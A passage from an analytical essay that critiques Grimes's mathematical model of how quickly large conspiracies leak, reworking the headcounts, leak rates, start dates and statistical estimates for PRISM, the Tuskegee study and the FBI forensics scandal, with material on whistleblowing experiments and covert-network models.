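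N could be the size of any of at least four groups. The largest is everyone who works for the institution. Some of these people work on the secret program, some of those understand what it is for, and a few of those could prove it to a sceptical stranger, usually because they have access to documents. N should count everyone who understands what the program is for, even if they have no proof, but not people who work on it without understanding it.

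Outsiders can often look up the size of an institution but seldom learn the size of the other groups. An exception is the President's Surveillance Program, under which the NSA wiretapped communications without warrants from October 2001, several years before PRISM. By January 2007 the NSA had cleared 3,033 people for the program, according to its inspector general's *ST-09-0002 Working Draft* (2009), which leaked in June 2013. Of these, 1,936 were NSA staff, and most of the others were at the CIA and FBI. The NSA staff cleared for the program were equal to about one-fifteenth of the 30,000 employees in the PRISM estimate.

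These people did not all know the same things. Until May 2005, a basic clearance covered only the fact that the program existed, and a higher one was needed to see data about its targets. Someone with the basic clearance could have told a reporter about the program but would have had little evidence. The president's written authorization was kept in a safe in the director's office, and most of the operations staff could not see it, including the official who approved targets for wiretapping. The vice president's counsel refused to give the NSA's top lawyer the legal opinion behind it and only read him a few paragraphs over the phone. The scandal was about whether the program was legal, and an employee could know exactly what the program did without knowing that.

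The count covers only government bodies, so it also leaves out people at the telephone companies that supplied much of the data. Mark Klein, who leaked part of the story in 2006, had been a technician at one of them, AT&T.

### Conspirators, insiders and bystanders

In *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence* (Synthese, 2019), the philosopher M R. X. Dentith objects that no conspirator exposed any of the three scandals used to estimate the leak rate. Snowden was, by his own account, an outsider who discovered the surveillance. Buxtun was a worried health official whose managers had not taken him seriously, and Whitehurst found the bad forensic work while checking it. Dentith concludes that the three cases cannot be used to measure how often conspirators give themselves away.

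Dentith also objects that an institution is not a conspiracy. A plot can look large even if only a few members know its full extent. The rest may be lackeys or may not realize they are conspiring. NSA staff could process data without knowing the agency had obtained it illegally, and FBI agents could use hair evidence in court without knowing it was unreliable.

Hagen agrees about institutions but finds a flaw in the argument about whistleblowers. Even if Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst weren't conspirators, they worked inside or for the institutions concerned, so Grimes could fairly reply that such people are more likely than outsiders to come across a secret. Hagen thinks the number that matters is how many people were in a position to find out. He thinks this number has little to do with the institution's size and is probably too vague to measure, so this kind of study may not be feasible.

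The formula covers anyone who knows the secret, guilty or not. A person who stumbles on the secret and understands it counts as knowing it from that day on, and can expose it as well as a plotter can. Dentith's point about whistleblowers matters more for the value of p. Someone who discovers wrongdoing usually has less to lose by reporting it than someone who took part, so a rate estimated from discoverers is probably too high for a program that only willing participants know about.

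The definition of who knows the secret also affects whether N is too high or too low. The Tuskegee researchers published in medical journals what they hid from the patients, so any doctor could read it. The count of 6,700 Public Health Service officers includes many who had never heard of the study, but it leaves out people outside the Service who had read about it in those journals. Grimes treats his headcounts as upper limits, but the Tuskegee figure is not obviously one.

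### The case for counting everyone

Grimes accepts that only people with adequate knowledge of a deception should count towards N, and he chose broad counts for the three scandals to keep p low. For the FBI scandal, he set N at 500 rather than counting only the 28 hair analysts, because Whitehurst's disclosures revealed problems across the forensic department.

Grimes needed a different reason to use a large N for the plots he wanted to refute, because there a large N makes exposure more likely. He argued that scientists outside a fraud would discover it. In 2021 he added the example of the tobacco industry, whose efforts to hide the dangers of smoking came to light through scientific investigation.

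A scientist who might notice faked data is a source of outside discovery, which the model leaves out. Such scientists belong in N only if the plot would fail without recruiting them, which Hagen doubts. If a team at Merck found a cure for cancer and its managers suppressed it, nobody at Novartis or Pfizer would need to know, and neither would most people at Merck. Peer reviewers may be unable to spot a few altered numbers, and they have little reason to look when the result is the one they expected.

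Estimates of how many people a plot needs can differ widely, as in a radio debate that Hagen describes. Grimes said that a vaccine plot at the US Centers for Disease Control and the World Health Organization would need 25,000 to 50,000 active collaborators. Andrew Wakefield, whose retracted paper hinted at a link between autism and the MMR vaccine, replied that five people had been enough to produce fraudulent data. When challenged to justify his figure, Grimes cited his own 2016 paper. But that paper started from the total staff of the two agencies, so it could not show that every employee would have to be involved. The medical evidence against the link, which does not depend on a headcount, is a better reply to Wakefield.

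### What the count does to the leak rate

Because the date of exposure fixes only N times p, the leak rate is a hundred times higher if 300 people understood PRISM, and not 30,000. (The number 300 is only an illustration.) With the corrected hazard and the same assumed 50% chance of exposure within six years:

| People in the know about PRISM | Person-years | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|
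| 30,000 | 180,000 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3,000 | 18,000 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 300 | 1,800 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ |

The clearance figures for the earlier wiretapping program allow a less hypothetical comparison. The NSA had cleared over 190 people after 30 days and over 500 by June 2002. If the number then rose steadily to 3,033, cleared people had accumulated about 5,400 person-years by December 2005, when The New York Times revealed the program. With the usual assumption of a 50% chance of exposure by then, the leak rate is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per person per year. Counting 30,000 staff over the same period would give 5.5 × 10⁻⁶, about 24 times lower.

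Counting all the staff, instead of only those who knew the secret, can still give a correct prediction. If one in a hundred employees knew the secret in the old case and one in a hundred would know it in the new one, counting everyone makes p a hundred times too low and the new N a hundred times too high, so the errors cancel when the two are multiplied. In general, if a fraction f of the staff knew in the old case and a fraction g would know in the new one, a calculation from staff numbers multiplies the true hazard by f/g. It therefore overstates the hazard when a smaller fraction of the staff would know in the new case.

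The supposed moon-landing hoax is a good test because Hagen suggests that only a few hundred people need have been in a position to reveal it, about a thousandth of NASA's workforce. If the group stays the same size, the time until a 95% chance of exposure is:

| Leak rate estimated from | People counted at NASA | Years to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| All 30,000 NSA staff | All staff (411,000) | 1.9 |
| 300 people in the know at the NSA | One in a hundred (4,110) | 1.9 |
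| 300 people in the know at the NSA | One in a thousand (411) | 19 |
| All 30,000 NSA staff | One in a thousand (411) | 1,900 |

The last row combines a leak rate per employee with a count of people in the know, an easy mistake that stops the errors from cancelling. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, the philosopher Ryan Ross applied Grimes's rate to small plots, such as one by a few CIA officers to kill President Kennedy. He found that a group of 100 would have only a 4% chance of exposure within a century and would need about 7,327 years to reach 95%. Ross followed the published method, and his conclusion that the method cannot rule out small conspiracies follows from it. But if 300 people knew about PRISM, the rate per person in the know is a hundred times higher, and his 100 plotters would reach 95% in about 75 years.

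Grimes counts total staff both when he estimates the leak rate and when he applies it. Dentith complains that he was charitable in the estimate but "changed the goalposts" in the application. This is only partly right, because counting total staff both times is consistent and allows the errors to cancel. But Grimes cannot then present his results as a best case for the conspirators, because the inflated N in the new case offsets the low p. His results also depend on the assumption that NASA or Pfizer would let as large a share of its staff in on the secret as the NSA did, and he offers no evidence about the NSA's share.

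The choice of which institution's workforce to count is also partly arbitrary. Hagen points out that NASA is part of the US government, yet nobody would count the entire federal workforce as participants in a moon hoax.

### Leaks that exposed nothing

The model's other assumption is that one leak is enough. Hagen replies that several people had revealed the NSA's surveillance before Snowden did.

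Klein learned at AT&T that the NSA had set up secret rooms in the company's offices to tap internet traffic. He gave his documents to the Los Angeles Times and worked with one of its reporters for two months, according to Democracy Now!'s *Whistleblower LA Times Heeded Government Request to Quash Internet Spy Story*. The paper then dropped the story. In Computerwoche's interview *The NSA wiretapping story that nobody wanted*, Klein blamed the government, since the Times had talked to the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA. The editor, Dean Baquet, confirmed those conversations but denied that they had influenced him. He told ABC News that he and his managing editor "could not figure out what was going on" from Klein's highly technical documents (quoted in Boing Boing, 2014).

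Thomas Drake and William Binney, both NSA employees, fared no better. Drake alerted Congress and went to a newspaper reporter only after official channels had failed, and the government prosecuted him. Binney also faced heavy-handed efforts to silence him. Hagen says that the press covered their troubles without establishing that the surveillance was real, and that Snowden succeeded because he had proof.

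Hagen makes the public sound more indifferent than it was. The journalist Julian Sanchez recalls that the 2005 New York Times story started the modern debate about NSA surveillance. A much fuller account came out only with the 2013 documents. And if PRISM began six years before Snowden's leak, Klein spoke out before it existed. These were failed or partial leaks about the NSA's surveillance in general, so they do not show that three people had already tried to reveal PRISM itself.

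Exposure can come in stages, so a modeler has to choose which date to count. The warrantless program began about four years before the newspaper story and nearly twelve years before the inspector general's draft leaked. If the number of people is held constant, using the later date gives a leak rate just over a third as high.

The Tuskegee study is a clearer example because all the failed attempts concerned the same secret. Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose it before he succeeded in 1972. Hagen also cites the historian Susan Reverby on a group of African-American professionals who wrote an editorial condemning the study and sent it to The New York Times and The Washington Post, without result. The group included Bill Jenkins, an employee of the Public Health Service. At the FBI, Whitehurst complained to his superiors and then to the Department of Justice, lost his job, and waited ten years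 to be vindicated.

### Speaking and being believed

The leak rate is therefore a product of two quantities:

p = s × q

Here s is the rate at which a person who knows the secret discloses it, and q is the chance that a disclosure convinces the relevant audience. Grimes in effect sets q to 1. This distorts his estimate less than Hagen suggests, because Grimes fitted p to the dates when the scandals broke. Those dates already reflect earlier leaks that came to nothing, so the fitted p estimates s times q. It becomes unreliable when applied to a secret that is easier or harder to prove, because q would be different.

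Many things can change q. Hagen lists the available evidence, how easily opponents can discredit the whistleblower, whether a half-innocent explanation is available, and how badly powerful people want to bury the story. Dentith adds an idea from the philosopher Lee Basham, that some truths are so damaging that no editor or official will publish or act on them. Dentith's example is from New Zealand, where doctors deliberately undertreated women diagnosed with cervical cancer as part of a trial the women did not know about. Dentith writes that the authorities ignored the whistleblowers because acting on their claims would have made the public lose trust in the medical profession.

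A small group with proof can add more to the hazard than a much larger group without it, because q is higher for people with proof. Suppose that 3,000 people know about a program but have no documents, 100 others have documents, and each person speaks out at a rate of 10⁻³ per year. If an audience believes 1% of the undocumented disclosures and half of the documented ones, the 3,000 add 0.03 per year to the hazard and the 100 add 0.05. A government could therefore more than halve the hazard by restricting access to the documents, even if the same number of people knew about the program.

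Splitting the rate also changes what an outsider can infer from silence. If 300 people share a secret that has a 50% chance of exposure over six years, and one disclosure in four exposes it, the expected number of disclosures is about 2.8 and the chance that nobody says anything is only 6%. Hearing no allegation of any kind would therefore be much stronger evidence that there is no secret than the absence of a confirmed scandal.

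Outsiders rarely know whether anyone has talked. People may confide in a spouse or a friend and the story may stop there, as Hagen notes. Many public allegations, on the other hand, are false. E. Howard Hunt, a CIA operative convicted over Watergate, made a deathbed statement about a plot to kill Kennedy, and it has not persuaded historians or the government. His statement could be a true leak that failed or a false claim that people were right to reject. Researchers estimating q can identify failed leaks only for secrets that later came out, and even then they miss attempts that left no trace.

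### Which audience has to be convinced

Ross counts a conspiracy as exposed only if a reputable news source affirms it. That test makes sense for a theory about the moon landing, and it suits the three scandals in the 2016 paper, which all became news. Other audiences have other standards, and the evidence from Klein that baffled the editors in Los Angeles was what lawyers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group in San Francisco, needed. In *The Whistleblower Who Uncovered the NSA’s ‘Big Brother Machine’*, Cindy Cohn recalls his unannounced visit to EFF in January 2006 and credits him with the evidence to prove that the government was secretly wiretapping Americans. EFF sued AT&T. When Klein later went to Washington to oppose legal immunity for the telephone companies, The New York Times and The Washington Post both interviewed him and published articles, according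 to EFF.

A foreign government that suspects a treaty breach is closer to the lawyers than to the editors, because it has experts who can read technical documents and a strong interest in the answer. Hagen similarly argues that the silence of Soviet astronomers, who tracked the moon landing flight, is weighty evidence because they would have wanted to expose a hoax. A government also doesn't need to be certain before it acts. A name or a location may be enough for it to point a satellite at a building or ask for an inspection, and it can then find the proof itself.

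The same disclosures can therefore produce different leak rates, depending on what counts as exposure. If 500 people know a secret for a year and each speaks out at a rate of 10⁻³ per year, the expected number of disclosures is 0.5. If one disclosure in ten would convince a newspaper, the chance of public exposure is about 5%. If half of disclosures would lead a foreign government to investigate, the chance of an investigation is 22%. A leak rate fitted to the dates of newspaper stories would be five times too low for predicting foreign investigations.

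That calculation assumes that every disclosure reaches the foreign government. Buxtun, Whitehurst and Drake all first complained to their own managers or legislature, and a rival learns nothing from a complaint that stays inside the country. A rival that does learn the secret may also keep it. Dentith notes that intelligence agencies may share information with a foreign power only if they trust it not to leak. In that case, historical records show when the public found out, which may be years after another government did.

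A lower standard of proof also means accepting more false reports. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American and British governments asked the public to trust secret evidence about weapons of mass destruction. Dentith suggests that the evidence was weak and that officials gave it too much weight because it was politically convenient. A government that wants to believe a defector will detect real violations sooner, but it will accuse more states that have kept to the agreement.

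## Whether each person leaks at a constant and independent rate

Even with the right headcount and audience, the model assumes that everyone who knows the secret leaks at a constant rate, whatever the others do. Grimes defends this assumption only briefly. He notes that Poisson statistics describe cars arriving at a traffic light and radiation damage to DNA, and he expects them to hold for conspiracies as well. But people who know a secret may fear losing their jobs and may watch what their colleagues do, so their leak rates could change over time and depend on one another.

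### Rates that change over time

How readily people talk depends on what they expect to happen to them afterwards. *Snitches Get Stitches* (2020) models the decision as a game in which an insider, Alice, can take her information to a reporter. The reporter trusts her with probability w. The outside world may then back the reporter, back the wrongdoer or stay neutral, and a regulator gives her strong protection with probability z. Alice leaks if her expected payoff is positive, so she stays silent even when it is only slightly negative, and may talk as soon as a safer reporting channel makes it positive. This differs from the small, steady chance of talking that a constant leak rate assumes.

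According to the review *Whistleblowing in financial practice*, legal protection and reporting mechanisms make employees more likely to come forward because they feel safer from retaliation. The risks they face include losing their job, their reputation or a court case. People who have retired or been fired no longer have that job to lose, so their leak rate may jump when they leave. *Examining Whistleblowing Intention*, a survey of telecom employees in Pakistan, also considers how serious people think the wrongdoing is, how much regret they anticipate and how much they rationalize. These factors could raise or lower the leak rate. News that a program has killed someone may shock a participant into talking, while years of taking part may give them more excuses and more to be ashamed of.

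A leak rate that changes over time, p(s), goes into the same integral that Grimes's correction introduced for a changing headcount:

probability of exposure = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ N(s) p(s) ds)

Suppose 1,000 people each leak at a rate of p = 10⁻⁵ per year, and a public scandal about a similar program raises that rate tenfold for one year out of ten. The nine quiet years contribute 0.09 expected exposing leaks and the bad year 0.1, so the chance of exposure over the decade is 17%, compared with 9.5% without the scandal. A constant rate of 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, the average over the ten years, gives the same 17% for the decade. But it puts the chance of exposure in any single year at 1.9%, when the true figure is 1% in a quiet year and 9.5% in the bad one.

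If people get used to keeping a secret, most of the risk comes early. Suppose the leak rate for the same 1,000 people starts at 10⁻⁴ and halves every two years. The chance of exposure is 13% in the first two years and only 25% over all time, whereas a constant rate of 10⁻⁴ would give 63% in a decade.

Grimes ignored such changes for lack of data, except in his scenario of murdered plotters, where each survivor's leak rate rises as fast as the number of survivors falls. His graph starts with 5,000 people and halves the group every five years for 50 years. With the leak rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ that he uses in another graph, the chance of exposure reaches 16% if each survivor's leak rate stays constant, and 71% if the survivors panic and it rises, the same as if nobody had died. About five people are left by then, and if they have panicked, each is about a thousand times more likely to talk in a given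 year than at the start.

Grimes has no data to show that fear grows at exactly that pace. If each halving made the survivors four times as likely to talk, instead of twice as likely, the killings would raise the chance of exposure after 20 years from 39% to 93%.

### Waiting for someone else to speak

When many people know a secret, each of them has a reason to leave the risk of speaking to somebody else. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. One volunteer is enough to produce a benefit b for everyone in the group, volunteering has a cost c that is smaller than b, and all n people choose at the same time. Someone who is alone will volunteer. In a larger group, a person is indifferent when the payoff from volunteering, b − c, equals the payoff from waiting, which is b times the chance that at least one of the others acts. If each person volunteers with probability v, then

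b − c = b[1 − (1 − v)^(n−1)], so v = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

and the chance that nobody volunteers is (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If the cost is half the benefit, that chance is zero for one person, 25% for two, 46% for ten and almost 50% for a thousand. So adding people makes silence more likely, the opposite of what happens in the constant-rate model.

Laboratory results support only half of this theory. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) summarizes the wider experimental literature similarly.

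Outside the laboratory, group size may not affect even an individual's chance of volunteering. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2020), in *Volunteering at the Workplace under Incomplete Information*, hired almost 2,800 online workers for a simple rating task and then asked them to volunteer for a second round. A single volunteer was enough to earn the whole group a bonus. Workers in groups volunteered less than those whose pay depended only on their own choice, but the size of the group, which went up to 400, made no difference. A few more minutes of rating is a mild burden, though, compared with losing a career for leaking.

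*Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) tested a choice closer to the real decision to leak. In the experiment, a proposer divided a pot of money, and only the proposer and one or two insiders knew its size. Outsiders could reject an offer that looked unfair. If the pot was small, insiders gained by revealing its size, because outsiders might otherwise reject a low but fair offer. If it was large, only concern for others could lead an insider to speak.

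Close to 60% of insiders spoke up when nobody else could. When a second insider could also speak, the share fell to 20% for a large pot but did not fall for a small one. If the two insiders decided independently, the chance that at least one spoke when the pot was large was 1 − 0.8², or 36%, so the secret was safer with two insiders than with one. If each had been as likely to speak as a lone insider, the chance would have been about 84%.

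Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, worked out when adding people backfires. In the experiment, 378 subjects decided whether to pay €3 out of €10 so that a recipient with nothing would get €5. One payer was enough. The shares who paid are averages over all rounds, and the other two columns follow from them if people in a group decide independently:

| People who could pay | Share who paid | Chance that at least one paid | The same, if all had acted as they did alone |
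|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| 2 | 43% | 68% | 81% |
| 3 | 36% | 74% | 91% |

Adding people still helped, but by less than the constant-rate model would predict. Subjects were also less likely to pay if they knew that others were generous. Among those who had paid when alone, 60% paid in groups of three drawn from mostly ungenerous people, compared with 40% in groups drawn from mostly generous ones.

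One person alone did better than a group only if at least about five in six people would have paid on their own. Campos-Mercade found a similar threshold, around 80%, in 80 earlier studies of bystanders, but warns that the pattern comes partly from the method of comparison. Very few people who know a secret would reveal it even if no one else could, so a larger group should still be more likely to leak.

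In the same model, if a large group has few willing people, none of them can count on another to speak, so they all do and the constant-rate formula holds. They begin to hold back once the expected number of willing people passes about ln(b/c), which is 0.69 if the cost c is half the benefit b. Above that point, the chance that someone speaks stays at about 1 − c/b, or 50% in this example, however many people join.

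Waiting would therefore leave a 5% risk of exposure unchanged but would undermine predictions of near-certain exposure, such as Grimes's for the moon landing. The ceiling is probably too strict, since larger groups in laboratory experiments were less likely to stay silent. The game also gives each person only one chance to act and doesn't let them talk to the others, whereas people who share a real secret can wait for years and sound each other out.

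Colleagues can also encourage each other to speak up. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, a systematic review, reports that people had a weaker intention to report wrongdoing when there were other witnesses, but three of four studies linked a cohesive group to a stronger intention. If the first leak is enough to expose a conspiracy, people who leak because someone else did have no effect on when it is exposed. They matter when people don't believe the first leak until a second person confirms it.

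Failed leaks may also have a common cause. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a model of Britain's National Health Service, describes a coalition that conceals wrongdoing by declining reports about it. Until somebody investigates the coalition, its members have the same incentive to decline the next report. If ten reports each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 65%. If one coalition handled all ten and had a 90% chance of suppressing them all, that chance would be only 10%.

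### Secrecy against communication

Whoever runs a secret program can also influence who knows whom. Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, treat a covert organization as a network whose links join people who communicate. More links make coordination easier but give an investigator more to follow.

They score each network on information and on secrecy, and look for the one with the highest product of the two. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) gives the equations. Information is

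I = n(n − 1) / Σ ℓᵢⱼ

where ℓᵢⱼ is the number of links on the shortest path from person i to person j, and the sum covers every pair in both directions. I equals 1 if everyone talks to everyone. Secrecy is

S = Σ αᵢuᵢ

where αᵢ is the probability that an investigator finds person i, and uᵢ is the fraction of the network that then stays hidden. In the simplest version, the investigator is equally likely to find anyone and then detects each of that person's links with probability r. A person with dᵢ links therefore has uᵢ = (n − rdᵢ − 1)/n.

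For ten people, the scores of a star, in which everyone communicates only with one central person, and a complete network, in which everyone communicates with everyone, are:

| Network | Information | Secrecy, r = 0.2 | Product, r = 0.2 | Secrecy, r = 0.8 | Product, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Complete | 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The star network is better than the complete network when r exceeds one half. If people with more links are also easier to find, the star's central person becomes a liability, and the best networks are cellular, such as a ring or wheel with some extra links.

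In Grimes's model, one leak ends the secret, but an outer member of a star can identify only the central person. A program organized like this could survive a defector, and far fewer people would know the whole secret than work on the program. But the network model has no leak rate per year, so it cannot predict when a secret will come out. *Optimizing Topological Cascade Resilience Based on the Structure of Terrorist Networks* (Gutfraind, 2010) also finds that star-shaped cells are best at stopping one member's exposure from spreading to the rest, but that under some conditions this protection reduces efficiency too much.

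If investigators find people through their communications, the risk of detection can grow faster than the number of members. A complete network, in which every member is linked to every other, has 190 links with 20 people and 780 with 40. The 2019 review cites an estimate that investigators will probably detect a complete network once it has about 1/(2r²) members, where r is the chance of detecting any one link. That is 5,000 people if r is 1% and 50 if r is 10%.

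Real networks only partly match the theory. *Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against Disruption* finds support for it in the group behind the 2002 Bali bombing and in a New York heroin network. But the review describes other terrorist networks, in Madrid and South East Asia, that grew denser as they prepared their attacks and did little to reorganize for secrecy. Their risk of discovery probably rose as the attacks approached, and a model with a constant leak rate would not capture that increase.

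### Differences between people and between programs

Individual leak rates add up, so the differences between people average out in a large program. Suppose 1,000 people have an average leak rate of 10⁻³ per year, so that the total hazard is one per year. If they all have exactly that rate, the chance of exposure within a year is 63.2%. The chance is still 63.2% if each person's rate is drawn from a gamma distribution with the same average and shape 0.5, in which most values are below the average and a few are far above it.

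The result is very different if whole programs vary. Keep the average hazard at one per year, but draw each program's hazard from that same distribution. A quarter of programs then have a hazard below 0.1 per year, and a tenth have one above 2.7. Averaged over all programs, the chance of exposure within t years is

1 − (1 + mt/k)^(−k)

where m is the average hazard and k is the shape. For one year this gives 1 − 1/√3, or 42%.

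A cruder example shows why the chance drops. If half of all programs never leak and the other half have a hazard of two per year, the average hazard is still one per year. Within a year, 86% of the leaky programs come out and none of the others do, so 43% come out overall. A program can come out only once, so the extra hazard of the leaky ones cannot make up for the ones that never leak.

| Years | Exposure, same hazard for all | Exposure, hazard varies | Average hazard of programs still secret, if hazard varies |
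|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 22% | 18% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 63% | 42% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 95% | 62% | 0.14 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 78% | 0.05 |

The variation barely affects the result while the risk of exposure is small, but it matters a great deal when the model predicts near-certain exposure. If the repaired leak rate from PRISM, 3.85 × 10⁻⁶, is the average and programs vary this much, a moon-landing hoax would have a 50% chance of exposure after 11 months instead of five. Reaching a 95% chance would take 126 years instead of 1.9. The shape parameter of 0.5 is only an illustration. Grimes's three leak rates differ by a factor of 60, although his rough headcounts may account for part of that.

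A shared culture is one likely source of such differences. *Whistleblowing in financial practice* describes open workplaces that encourage reporting and toxic ones that stifle it. If the culture raises or lowers everyone's rate together, the differences no longer average out, even across a thousand colleagues, and an outsider who doesn't know the culture faces the same uncertainty as someone picking a program at random.

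The hazard in the table's last column falls even though no program has become better at keeping its secret. The leaky programs are exposed first, so a growing share of those still secret are well kept. In the cruder example, programs that never leak are half of the total at the start and 88% of those still secret after a year. The hazard would also fall if people grew more discreet over time, and the dates on which secrets came out are not enough to show which of the two happened.

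## Fitting a leak rate to a few exposed programs

The usual way to estimate a rate is to divide the number of events by the person-time at risk, which for secrets means dividing exposures by the person-years before them. PRISM was exposed once, after 180,000 person-years if all NSA staff count, so the estimate is 1/180,000, or 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ per person per year. From the same data, Grimes got 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ by assuming PRISM had a 50% chance of exposure within its six years.

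### Two estimates from one scandal

The division follows from the constant-rate model. If N people share a secret, the probability density for exposure at time T is the chance that the secret survives until then, multiplied by the hazard:

Np × exp(−NpT)

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value of p that makes this density as large as possible. Its logarithm is ln N + ln p − NpT, which peaks where 1/p = NT, so p = 1/(NT). For k exposed programs the logarithms add up, and the estimate becomes

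p = k / (N₁T₁ + N₂T₂ + … + NₖTₖ)

Grimes's one-half rule treats the observed duration as the median for a program of that kind, while the division treats it as the mean. In a constant-rate model the median is 0.69 times the mean, so the one-half rule gives a lower rate. For PRISM the rule would give 3.85 × 10⁻⁶, but the error in Grimes's formula for φ raises this to 4.09 × 10⁻⁶.

For a single scandal, the one-half rule is a reasonable estimate. It is too high half the time and too low half the time, whereas 1/(NT) is too high 63% of the time, because most secrets come out before the mean duration. But Grimes presents his figure as a lower bound, which should be too high much less than half the time. At a leak rate of 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, about one-fourteenth of his figure, PRISM would have had only a 5% chance of coming out within six years.

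### Pooling the three cases

Grimes did not pool the cases, but together PRISM, the Tuskegee study and the FBI laboratory had three exposures in 350,500 person-years, a rate of 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ per person per year.

| Case | Person-years | One-half rule | Exposures divided by person-years | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 180,000 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
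| Tuskegee | 167,500 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| FBI forensics | 3,000 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.9 × 10⁻³ |
| All three | 350,500 | – | 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The intervals come from the Poisson distribution. For the pooled data, the lower end is the rate at which three or more exposures would have had a 2.5% chance. The expected number of exposures is then 0.62, which gives a rate of 0.62/350,500, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. The upper end is the rate at which three or fewer exposures would have had a 2.5% chance, which happens when the expected number is 8.77.

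This method treats the person-years as fixed and the number of exposures as random. But Grimes took exactly one exposure from each case, so the number of exposures was fixed and chance determined how many person-years passed before each one. An interval designed for such data has the same lower end and a slightly smaller upper end, 2.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Even if the model is right, three cases are too few to estimate the leak rate precisely. For a conspiracy of 1,000 people over ten years, the pooled interval implies a chance of exposure between just under 2% and 22%.

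### Whether one rate fits all three

The interval is also too narrow, because it accounts only for chance in the timing of each exposure. Its calculation treats the leak rate as the same for staff at the NSA, the Public Health Service and the FBI, yet the estimate for the FBI is about 60 times each of the other two.

The FBI case accounts for a third of the exposures but less than 1% of the person-years. At the pooled rate, 500 people would have had only a 2.5% chance of being exposed within six years. A fair test must also allow for the possibility that either of the other two cases could have been the early one. If all three cases had the same rate, the chance that the smallest would make up a share x or less of the total person-years is 1 − (1 − 3x)², which is 5% for x = 3,000/350,500. A common rate therefore fits badly, but three cases are too few to rule it out on statistical grounds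 alone.

Another reason to doubt it is Hagen's argument that the three scandals are not of the same type. He describes the FBI case as rather pedestrian, involving continuing low-level malpractice rather than an elaborate plot run from the top. Snowden's disclosures took meticulous planning and enormous personal risk, so Hagen doubts that they can show what normally happens. Uneven headcounts could also produce part of the gap.

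Because the rates differ between programs, the estimate depends on how they are averaged. Pooling weights each case by its person-years, so the result mostly reflects the two big agencies. A plain average of the three rates is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, 13 times the pooled figure, and the geometric mean is 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. The plain average is right for estimating the short-term risk of a new program that is equally likely to resemble any of the three. The pooled rate suits a program that resembles the two large ones.

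A rough way to allow for such differences is to treat the logarithms of the three rates as a random sample from a normal distribution. The 95% interval for the rate of a typical program then runs from about 7 × 10⁻⁸ to 7.5 × 10⁻³, so its upper end is more than 100,000 times its lower end. For 1,000 people over ten years, the chance of exposure across this interval ranges from below 0.1% to near certainty. The normal distribution is a guess, and three data points are too few to check it.

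### When the clock starts

A program's duration depends on when there was first a secret to reveal. For the FBI scandal, Grimes used six years rather than 66, which raised the estimated leak rate more than tenfold. He dated the Tuskegee scandal from 1947, after penicillin had become an effective treatment, which gave a duration of 25 years. Counting from the start of the study in 1932 would give 40 years.

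Hagen calls the Tuskegee date a moral error. He thinks the study was unethical from the beginning, because the doctors deceived the men about their disease and experimented on them without consent. He adds that ethics is the wrong test anyway, since the question is how long a large group can keep a secret. He also suspects that Grimes had a conclusion in mind and that a shorter duration suited it.

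The definition of a person in the know helps separate the two disputes. An FBI examiner in 1932 who believed in his methods had nothing to reveal, so Grimes was right to leave out the early decades, although somebody may well have known of the problems before 1992. The Tuskegee staff knew from the first day that they were deceiving their patients, so by that definition the clock should start in 1932, as Hagen says.

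A later start has some justification, because p counts only leaks that lead to exposure. If the news would not have troubled the public of the 1930s, a disclosure in the early years had little chance of causing a scandal. But that argument doesn't support 1947 in particular. Hagen notes that many of the people involved apparently still thought the study was justified after penicillin arrived.

With a duration of 40 years, the one-half rule gives a Tuskegee leak rate of about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 4.2 × 10⁻⁶. This would be the lowest of the three rates, and Grimes used the lowest for his predictions. In the repaired model, it would lengthen the time until a moon-landing hoax has a 95% chance of exposure from 1.9 to 2.8 years, and the time for a vaccine cover-up confined to the two health agencies from 35 to 53 years. Hagen's correction therefore makes the smaller conspiracy theories noticeably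 more plausible but barely affects the largest.

The pooled rate moves less than the individual ones. The last column shows the chance that the smallest case would make up as small a share of the person-years as it does, if all three programs had the same leak rate:

| Tuskegee, years | FBI, years | Person-years, all three cases | Pooled rate | Chance under a common rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 | 350,500 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 5% |
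| 40 | 6 | 451,000 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 4% |
| 25 | 66 | 380,500 | 7.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 45% |
| 40 | 66 | 481,000 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 37% |

So the apparent evidence that leak rates differ between programs depends largely on the start date chosen for the FBI case. If that case is taken to have lasted 66 years, all three cases are quite compatible with a single rate. This is not a reason to prefer 66 years, which would require 500 people to have known about the bad science since 1932, but it means we can conclude little from the three cases.

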